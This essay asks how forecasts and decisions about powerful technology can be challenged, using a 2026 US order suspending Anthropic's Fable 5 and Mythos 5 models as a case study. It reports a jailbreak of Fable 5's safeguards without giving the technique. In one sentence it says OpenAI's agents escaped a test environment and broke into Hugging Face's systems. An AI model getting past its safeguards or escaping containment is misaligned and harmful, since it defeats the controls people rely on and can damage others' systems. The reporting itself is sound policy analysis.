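# Institutions for challenging forecasts and decisions about powerful technology

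## What does it take for a forecast or decision to be open to challenge?

People in charge of powerful technologies have to make decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out. A health ministry has to judge whether work on an engineered virus is safe enough to fund. An AI company has to judge whether criminals will find a use for its next system. Such judgements, like older ones about nuclear weapons, are often wrong, and the resulting decisions can be hard to undo. Fallibilists, who hold that any belief or plan may be mistaken, see this as a reason to let other people test such judgements early. A forecast or decision is *contestable* when others can challenge it with some prospect of changing it.

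### Forecasts and decisions

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a decision is a choice about what to do, based on forecasts and a view of what matters and how much. Suppose officials are considering withdrawing a product that criminals might misuse. Let *p* be the probability of serious misuse that withdrawal would prevent, *H* the harm that misuse would do, and *C* the loss to everyone who uses the product properly if it is withdrawn. In the simplest calculation, withdrawal is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*H*.

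Suppose two officials both put *p* at 5 per cent. One thinks the harm is a hundred times worse than the cost, and so would withdraw the product at anything above 1 per cent. The other thinks it is ten times worse, and would withdraw the product only above 10 per cent. They agree about the forecast but disagree about the decision, and further study of criminals will not settle their disagreement about how bad the harm is. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision therefore has to know whether the dispute is about the forecast or about how the harm compares with the cost.

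Forecasts are easier to challenge when they give numerical probabilities. An official who warns of "a serious risk" can claim to have been right whatever happens. If the official instead gives a 20 per cent chance of an attack by December, the absence of an attack does not refute the forecast, but anyone can check a long run of such forecasts against what happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 per cent chance, about one in five of them occur. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts do not show which days are more likely to be wet.

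There are few past cases from which to estimate the risks of powerful technologies. Acting on a forecast of disaster can also prevent anyone from testing it. If a government withdraws a product that looks dangerous and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the product was dangerous. So a challenger usually has to question the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast without waiting for the outcome.

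### The four conditions

A working challenge needs someone entitled to object, access to the evidence, a judge other than the decision-maker, and a consequence if the objection succeeds.

A right to challenge a forecast or decision matters because the people who can see a mistake often have the most to lose by pointing it out. An engineer who would lose their job for speaking up will often keep quiet, and so will a company that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next permit.

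An objector who can't see the evidence behind a forecast or decision can say only that the conclusion looks odd, and the decision-maker can always reply that the objector is missing something. Courts and parliaments have ways of showing secret material to a few cleared people without publishing it, which keeps much, though not all, of the benefit of having many people check it.

Someone other than the person who made the decision has to judge the challenge, because that person's reputation is at stake and they will tend to read the evidence much the same way the second time. The judge can be a court, a panel of scientists, or a scoring rule that everyone accepted beforehand.

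To be open to challenge, a forecast or decision must also change when someone raises a good objection. For example, the forecaster might revise the number, or the ministry might withdraw the order. It is not enough for an office to collect objections and agree with them if it then only files them.

These conditions can each be met to different degrees, but meeting one fully does not make up for lacking another. Full access to the evidence is of little use to a critic if the person being criticized is the only judge. Hearings also take time, and in an emergency the delay may do more damage than the error would have done.

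### The powers to criticise, to block and to act

Authority over a technology consists of several powers, which a society can give to different people or bodies. The power to criticise is the power to examine a judgement and say that it is wrong. The power to block, or veto, is the power to stop something from going ahead. The power to act is the power to go ahead without anyone else's permission. Under *centralised authority*, one person or body has the final say. Under *distributed authority*, several independent people or bodies share the power to judge, block or act.

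The effect of distributing authority over AI depends heavily on which power is distributed. If ten laboratories can criticise a plan, the planner hears ten opinions but still makes the decision. If each can veto the plan, the most cautious laboratory decides, and if each can go ahead alone, the boldest one does. Someone who favours distributing authority could therefore reasonably want all ten to be able to criticise a plan, but fear letting each launch independently.

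### The order of 12 June 2026

A dispute in the United States in June 2026 depended on nearly all of these distinctions. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, to defend computer systems. Both were frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

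Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

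At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, describes the terms from a copy Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic could not give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, "until further notice", and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so that night it switched both models off for every customer.

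The government did not publish the letter, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for some export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Lawyers disagreed about its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export at all.

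In the first days, the fullest public defence of the government's action came from David Sacks, an adviser to the president. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports his account. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had identified the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. He denied any link with an earlier quarrel over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, answered questions in Congress about Amazon's reported part in the affair. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had acted on its own assessment of the danger of letting the model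 spread.

There is a reasonable case for acting as the government did. If the bypass really provided access to a weapon, each further day of availability gave attackers more time to use it, and a detailed public explanation would have pointed them to it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, disputed this. It described the bypass as narrow and the software flaws found through it as minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. Before the launch, outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model's safeguards perfect. It therefore argued that a rule treating one narrow failure as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model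 deployments" across the industry.

Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". As Rozenshtein points out, Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay earlier that month, and had tied it to third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. The two sides disagreed over a forecast of how much extra harm would follow from leaving Fable 5 available, and over how one department had acted on its own forecast. Neither side publicly put a probability on that harm.

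Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, clearing Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list named more than 100, all US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed off. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter which, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5,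 Mythos 5*.

### How contestable was the order?

The requirement that someone be entitled to object was partly met. Anthropic argued its case by telephone before and after the letter came, and the letter set out how to apply for a licence. Officials told reporters that they had pleaded with the company for hours and regarded export controls as a last resort, so the company's objections got some attention. But these conversations took place at the government's discretion, and the government held no formal hearing before the order took effect. Customers had less opportunity to object. One US legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026).

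*Access to the evidence.* This condition was hardly met on 12 June, when Anthropic had only a verbal account from the government and a report that it believed, but was not sure, was the basis of the order. It was better met over the next two weeks, as Anthropic went through the report and the evidence with officials and with Amazon. In its later account, which is a little less dismissive than its first statement, Anthropic concedes that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and adds that every other model it tested could do the same. Such details come out when both sides look at the same material, and this one would have been more useful before the shutdown.

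People outside the talks had to rely on what each side chose to release. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Her opinion is informed, but Anthropic chose her to read the report. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, and asked who had prepared them, whether other models had the same capability, what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary, which partly addresses the concern about informing attackers.

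*A judge other than the decision-maker.* This condition was not met in any way that affected the outcome. Lutnick imposed the restriction and also ruled on whether Anthropic had done enough. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," Lutnick wrote in the second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In the same letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. The government did get second opinions, but not on Lutnick's decision. The National Security Agency checked Amazon's finding before the order, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), and a testing centre in Lutnick's own department, Commerce, examined the safeguards. Kessler confirmed to Congress that no other department had reviewed the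 order, and said that the law didn't require it.

The courts offered little more. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains that a person wronged by a federal agency can ordinarily ask a judge to review the agency's action under sections 701 to 706 of title 5. But the U.S. Code exempts most export-control functions from those sections. Some narrower claims are still possible. In one appeal, with an opinion by Judge Katsas (2022), companies argued that Commerce had overstepped "clear and mandatory" limits in the export-control law, which is much harder to show than that an agency weighed its evidence badly. *Out of Control*, a law journal article on a related export rule, rates domestic court challenges as "relative long shots". Legion LegalTech also had a timing problem, because courts decide only live disputes and the department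 lifted the controls a week after the company sued.

In Anthropic's other dispute with the government, by contrast, courts reviewed the Pentagon's decision. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, held that the Pentagon had acted illegally and found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in excluding the company's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

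*A consequence if the objection succeeds.* It is doubtful that this condition was met. The order lasted only 18 days, which is quick for a government, but nobody ever upheld an objection to it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic the restrictions would be lifted once the government's security concerns were met. Anthropic therefore had to satisfy the department, whether or not the department had been mistaken. The government can say that its pressure closed a hole and won useful promises, while Anthropic can say that the hole never mattered. Nobody had the job of deciding between them, so the next company learns that it may receive such a letter but very little about how much risk would prompt one. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", and OpenAI, Anthropic's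 main rival, had already limited the release of its own new model in late June at the administration's request.

The 9 June launch was also a decision, and it was more open to challenge. Anthropic had the power to launch Fable 5 and did so based on its own forecast that the model's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market. Government testers had examined the safeguards beforehand. Once the model was public, Amazon could test it without anyone's permission and take the result to a body that had not built the model and could stop it. Within four days, a critic had challenged Anthropic's judgement with evidence, an outside body had ruled on it, and Anthropic had faced a severe consequence. The judgement that replaced Anthropic's was subject to much weaker criticism, outside review and consequences. In June 2026, many people could criticise, a few companies could act, and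 one department held the power to block.

Later sections weigh the case for and against a single decision-maker, then examine several kinds of institution meant to supply what was missing here. Adversarial hearings and expert panels put a disputed fact before people who did not make the decision. Forecasting tournaments and betting markets let outsiders back a rival prediction, which is then judged by what happens. Protected dissent gives staff inside an organisation the right to object, and citizens' assemblies involve the public in questions of value that no forecast can settle. Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies try to get access to the evidence before a launch.

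## Why plan for being wrong about new technology?

### Mill, Popper and Hayek

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false act as if they could not be wrong. They may well be right, but they prevent everyone else from finding out.

Mill accepted the objection that governments have to act on their best judgement, and that nobody thinks they should give up collecting taxes because a tax might turn out to be a mistake. But he distinguished between presuming that an opinion is true because critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed, and presuming that it is true in order to stop them from trying. On Mill's view, a minister can ban a product at once because of a forecast, but has to leave critics free to attack the forecast.

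Mill thought actions should be less free than opinions. He thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His argument therefore supports giving everyone the power to criticise, but does not settle who should have the power to block or to act.

Karl Popper, an Austrian-British philosopher of science, extended the argument to institutions in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper held that scientists never know for certain that a theory is true, only that it has survived their attempts to disprove it so far. As an essay in The New Atlantis explains, he thought science owes its objectivity to researchers criticising each other's work, not to any special neutrality. He wanted politics to work in a similar way. He thought political philosophers should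 ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule, as they had long done.

This led Popper to prefer piecemeal reform to wholesale plans. A government that introduces a new kind of unemployment insurance can see whether it works and change it if it doesn't. But if it rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, it changes so many things at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper also expected a government attempting this to need strong central control and to suppress complaints that got in its way. It would then lose the reports that might have shown the plan was failing.

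The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for distrusting central plans in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that even planners who welcome criticism do not know enough, because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipping agent knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, but a ministry relying on statistics would not find out in time. Prices convey some of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

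Hayek conceded that a well-chosen group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, although someone would still have to choose them. The dangers of an engineered virus are largely a matter of scientific knowledge, but how people will use or misuse a technology depends much more on local knowledge. Amazon, for example, found the Fable 5 jailbreak even after long outside testing. Prices help less here, because a harm that nobody yet has to pay for does not raise any price. Hayek's argument supports taking warnings from many people, though whether many judges do better than one depends on mathematical conditions that the next section sets out.

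### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British writer on science and technology, applied Popper's fallibilism to new inventions in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions rarely hold at once, a problem he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow".

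Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908, people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen its effects on air quality or social life. Those effects are now obvious, but changing how cars are designed and used has become hard.

In 1908, people worried about dust from cars. In a House of Lords debate that July, recorded in Hansard (1908), a speaker complained of what cottagers beside the road had to put up with on dusty Sunday afternoons, their only holiday. A Royal Commission had suggested altering the cars, treating the roads or regulating speed. These were reasonable answers to the problem people had noticed, but nobody could have asked for action against photochemical smog. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recounts that a scientist named Haagen-Smit traced the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust only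 in the 1950s.

Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve this. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, quote his view that a technology's development depends on "a whole bundle of unknown factors". Its effects depend on what products people build with it and how they then change their behaviour. The usual way to decide under uncertainty, which the last section's test for withdrawing a product follows, is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and choose the option with the best expected result. Collingridge objected that people make early choices about a technology under ignorance, which is worse than risk because they cannot give a probability to an outcome, such as smog, that nobody has thought of.

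People who wait for evidence face what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the new one, so changing it means changing them too. Companies and workers also come to depend on it and resist changes to it.

According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), later writers have cited the dilemma far more often than they have engaged with the rest of Collingridge's work. One neglected idea is the hedging circle, in which acting on a forecast helps to make it come true. For example, planners expect electricity demand to grow and fear shortages more than waste, so they build plenty of power stations. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it. Demand rises as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right.

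Genus and Stirling also discuss Collingridge's writing on experts. In the 1930s one scientist, Robert Kehoe, so dominated research on lead in the environment that the limit for safe exposure was based on his findings, and the limit was wrong. Uneven funding and official secrecy make such mistakes harder to discover. Collingridge expected experts to disagree, and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates rather than staying neutral.

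Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but less disabling than Collingridge's starkest statements imply. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. An engineer can work out what a factory's chimney will emit even if the factory uses a new process. Harms that arise in ways nobody has noticed, as smog and ozone damage once did, are much harder to deal with, and so are technologies whose effects depend mostly on how people choose to use them. The article places AI in an especially difficult group, in which people argue about very different activities and risks under a single name.

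Nuclear power is an awkward case for Collingridge, who saw it as the clearest example of his dilemma. The same article puts the expected radiation deaths from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima at about zero, although the Fukushima evacuation led to roughly 50 deaths among ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and by the article's estimate about 4,000 more will die early from cancer. Pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers did not predict every way a reactor could fail, but they added layers of backup equipment, procedures and training so that an unforeseen failure would be less likely to spread. This record is good evidence that people can control the dangers of a technology they do not fully understand. The safety record does not address Collingridge's other complaint,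 that a reactor costs so much and takes so long to build that its owners can hardly change their minds.

### Corrigible decisions

Collingridge expected mistakes, so he wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct. A decision is *corrigible* if people can both discover a mistake in it and repair the damage quickly and cheaply. How corrigible it is depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of the error while it lasts, the time people need to correct it, and the cost of the remedy itself, which Collingridge called the control cost.

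Suppose a mistake does damage *e* each year, people take *d* years to discover it and *r* more years to correct it, and the remedy costs *K*. The total cost is then *e*(*d* + *r*) + *K*, plus spending on monitoring. Better monitoring reduces *d*, while a design that is easy to change reduces *r* and *K*.

Collingridge therefore advised people to keep several technologies available and to prefer many small units to a few large ones. He saw long construction times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure as warning signs. Genus and Stirling list the cases he studied, which include nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

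Suppose an electricity company can build one large power station for £2 billion, or ten small ones with the same total output for £240 million each. If it needs all the output, the small stations cost £2.4 billion, or £400 million more. But if demand turns out to be only half the forecast, the company can stop after five small stations, having spent £1.2 billion, which is £800 million less than the large station would have cost. Let *q* be the probability that the forecast is wrong in this way. The small stations are cheaper on average when 800*q* > 400(1 − *q*), or when *q* is more than one third.

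Collingridge also thought that learning by trial and error needed interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto", as he put it in a later book quoted by Genus and Stirling. A veto can stop a bad commitment, but it can also stop people from getting out of one, and some groups have a strong motive to use it that way once a technology is entrenched. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how weaker groups would get any real influence over it.

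### How much flexibility is worth buying?

Croy objects that nobody can apply Collingridge's advice without the forecasts that Collingridge rejects. Corrigibility costs money, and to decide whether to pay for it, the electricity company has to know whether *q* is above one third. Under real ignorance, it doesn't know this. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for pollution from cars, or the cost of not monitoring it. A developer also cannot spend its whole budget on finding and correcting mistakes, so someone has to decide how much is enough. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, even a modest amount may be too much. Croy thinks a less flexible approach can be at least as reasonable when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

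Croy makes a similar point about keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and there are always too many to count. People want to keep the options they will need later, and they can identify those only by forecasting. Collingridge had claimed that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy answers that this judgment does not show whether the flexibility is worth what people give up for it.

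Croy is right that flexibility can cost extra, but his objection has less force when it doesn't. If two designs cost the same and look equally good, anyone who expects to learn more later should choose the one that is easier to abandon. Even when flexibility costs extra, the company needs to know how often forecasts like its own have been badly wrong, which it can learn from past cases, rather than why demand might fall short. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge in roughly this way. On their account, people at an early stage may need knowledge about a class of similar decisions, even if they know little about how the new technology will work in practice. An estimate based on past mistakes is still a forecast, so Collingridge cannot avoid forecasting altogether, but such an estimate is much easier to make than a prediction of smog.

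Croy proposes keeping some corrigible options among those that people pursue. He argues that ignorance comes in degrees. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. When people know very little, they have no good reason to back a single approach and should try a varied set. As they learn more, they can concentrate on what works. This strategy takes less foresight than making every technology corrigible. Liebert and Schmidt object that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously could stop the development of new technologies, and Croy's strategy avoids this problem too.

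This is good advice for a government that funds energy research, where one failed project wastes some money and the others carry on. But someone has to pay to keep the corrigible option usable. If customers, suppliers and engineers all move to an inflexible design, the alternative may be unusable by the time anyone wants it. Variety also protects people only if one failure leaves the other projects unharmed. Suppose ten laboratories work on a dangerous virus, and nine use methods they can stop at any time. If the tenth lets the virus escape, the caution of the other nine does not help.

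### When nobody can undo the first error

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The fallout killed people, though historians dispute how many, and exposed more than a thousand others to serious levels of radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They discovered the size of their error almost immediately and could allow for it in later bombs, but they could not reverse the fallout.

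Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. If each trial carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 100 trials without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if the risk were 6 per cent each time, the chance of completing 50 trials without a disaster would be nearly 5 per cent.

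*Social Control of Technological Risks* raises a similar doubt about some apparent successes. In the early 1970s, biologists feared that genetic engineering might release a dangerous organism. Later, a few physicists feared that new particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the risks in each case, the research went ahead, and no disaster followed. The experts may have judged the risks well, or they may have misjudged them and been lucky.

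When a first error may be final, Popper's advice to try something and then correct it is of limited use. Mill's argument for open criticism becomes more important, because criticism can help only if it comes before the decision. Fallibilists can also ask for stronger evidence before releasing something than before pausing it, since a ministry can lift a ban on an experiment next year but cannot recall a released virus. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when patients die waiting for a treatment, so this reasoning does not justify banning everything that might go wrong. Genus and Stirling raise a related difficulty, which is that small, reversible steps may be too slow to address climate change. A later section considers the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some technologies could be so destructive that a few reckless users would be enough to cause catastrophe.

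### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, apply to AI the idea of keeping options open. They assume there is a real possibility that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They also assume that its abilities and risks are deeply uncertain, that its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that governments need years to learn to oversee it well.

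Winter and Bullock advise governments to avoid restrictive rules for now while preparing to regulate competently if needed. They want governments to make AI companies report on risks and publish their safety policies. Governments should also protect whistleblowers, hire experts, pay for testing and help companies guard their models against theft. Winter and Bullock also want rules that regulators can easily update. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million, so the bill's threshold would have been out of date almost at once.

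Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would have governments spend almost without limit on it. They think a measure can be worthwhile even if it has a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. This answers Croy's question about how much flexibility to buy, but the answer rests on a forecast. They acknowledge predicting that transformative AI may arrive and that it would probably have military as well as civilian uses. Croy thought people could make rough predictions of this kind. Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July and changed the period to about 15 years, which made little difference to the conclusion.

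The case for unlimited spending is weaker, because small chances of harm matter too. If a 5 per cent chance of a better outcome justifies almost any expense, a 5 per cent chance that officials will misuse their new capacity should also count heavily. Winter and Bullock take that danger seriously and leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They rely on well-designed rules to prevent abuse, and on elected politicians (in the United States, Congress and the White House) to oversee agencies.

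The order of 12 June 2026 shows a limit of that safeguard. Regular reporting might have given the Commerce Department and Anthropic better evidence to argue over before the shutdown. But White House oversight offers little protection when the White House supports the restriction. None of the essay's main proposals would have given Anthropic a judge outside the department. Bullock concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. One reader commented on the July article that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

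The strategy also depends on getting a warning in time. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute have all disclosed serious recent failures of the controls meant to contain AI agents. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting of incidents, powers to investigate them, and a government able to respond before the next major one.

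Those failures were serious, but people could recover from them, so governments had time to prepare. If the first clear sign of a danger is a disaster, the capacity to respond will come too late to prevent it. To guard against that possibility, a government would have to use a disputed forecast to decide whether to restrict a system that had not yet done any harm.

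## Do many judges do better than one?

A government that faces a disputed forecast can rely on one adviser or ask a hundred people. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when many people are more likely to be right than one. Political theorists have since used his result and similar newer ones to argue that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts.

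### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a panel votes on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. Condorcet assumed that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that the members' errors are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't make the others more or less likely to be wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

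Take three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of a correct majority for larger panels, and for judges who do not meet Condorcet's assumptions.

| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but sharing evidence that is sometimes misleading |
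|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares independent votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses may mislead, but over many tosses the true side almost always comes up more than half the time. If the coin is biased the other way, more tosses make a wrong majority more likely. When 101 judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 98 per cent of the time. Even intelligent people can be right less than half the time on a particular kind of question, for instance when a lying witness seems honest.

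Judges also differ in ability. Suppose one expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and a ministry adds two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time. If all three vote independently, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, because the colleagues sometimes wrongly outvote the expert. It would take about 40 independent judges as able as these colleagues to match the expert. A ministry that can reliably identify such an expert should rely on that person's judgment. Often it can't identify one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that choosing judges by a stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may exclude people who would have improved the result.

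A panel can also vote on the wrong question. All 101 judges could correctly say that misuse of a product is unlikely, but withdrawing it could still be right if the harm would be great enough. For rare disasters, a panel is more useful if its members give probabilities.

### When judges share their mistakes

A secret ballot stops judges from copying each other, but it does not make their errors independent. Judges who read the same misleading report tend to make the same mistake, even if they never meet. Shared training and methods have the same effect. Asking more physicists who shared the Castle Bravo designers' wrong assumption about lithium would not have corrected the forecast of the bomb's yield.

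The last column of the table shows how shared evidence limits the accuracy of a vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts." In three quarters of cases the shared evidence points the right way, and each judge is right 70 per cent of the time. In the other quarter it is misleading, and each judge is right only 30 per cent of the time. Overall, each judge is right 60 per cent of the time. A very large panel is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it cannot be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

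For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much shared error costs. Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each error has variance *v*, the error of their average has variance (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* independent judges has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

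*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.3, 100 judges are worth about three independent ones, and a million are worth hardly more, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five. An agency with ten advisers from the same laboratory would therefore gain more by replacing some of them with outsiders than by hiring ninety more from that laboratory. The formula is only a rough guide to votes. In the table's example of shared evidence, the correlation is 0.125. The formula then equates 101 judges with between seven and eight independent ones, but their majority does about as well as that of 11 independent judges.

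Before the order of 12 June 2026, for example, Amazon and at least five other companies called officials. The officials had several pieces of evidence if each company had tested Fable 5 itself, but only one if the others were passing on Amazon's finding.

### The diversity identity

When people give numbers instead of votes, averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose three analysts forecast how many serious accidents will happen at high-security laboratories next year. They say 6, 9 and 18, and the true number turns out to be 10. Their average forecast is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. Their own squared errors are 16, 1 and 64, which average 27. Their forecasts lie 5, 2 and 7 away from the crowd's forecast of 11, and the squares of those distances average 26. Statisticians call this last number the variance of the forecasts, and in this setting it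 measures diversity. The three numbers fit an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity.

The identity holds because each analyst's error is the difference between their forecast and the crowd's, plus the difference between the crowd's forecast and the truth. After squaring and averaging, the cross terms cancel because differences from an average add up to zero. Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, though it can easily be larger than the best member's.

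Adding diversity does not always reduce the crowd's error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, explains that changing the diversity of a set of forecasts means changing the forecasts themselves, which usually changes the individual errors too. If the third analyst says 24 instead of 18, diversity rises from 26 to 62, but the average individual error rises from 27 to 71, so the crowd's error rises from 1 to 9. Disagreement helps when it comes from people who know different things, but an outlandish guess adds just as much to the measured diversity.

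### Can a random team beat the best one?

Condorcet's judges choose between given answers, but people often have to find an answer, such as a safer design for a reactor. The economist Lu Hong and Scott Page, who studies complex systems, built a computer model of such a search in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

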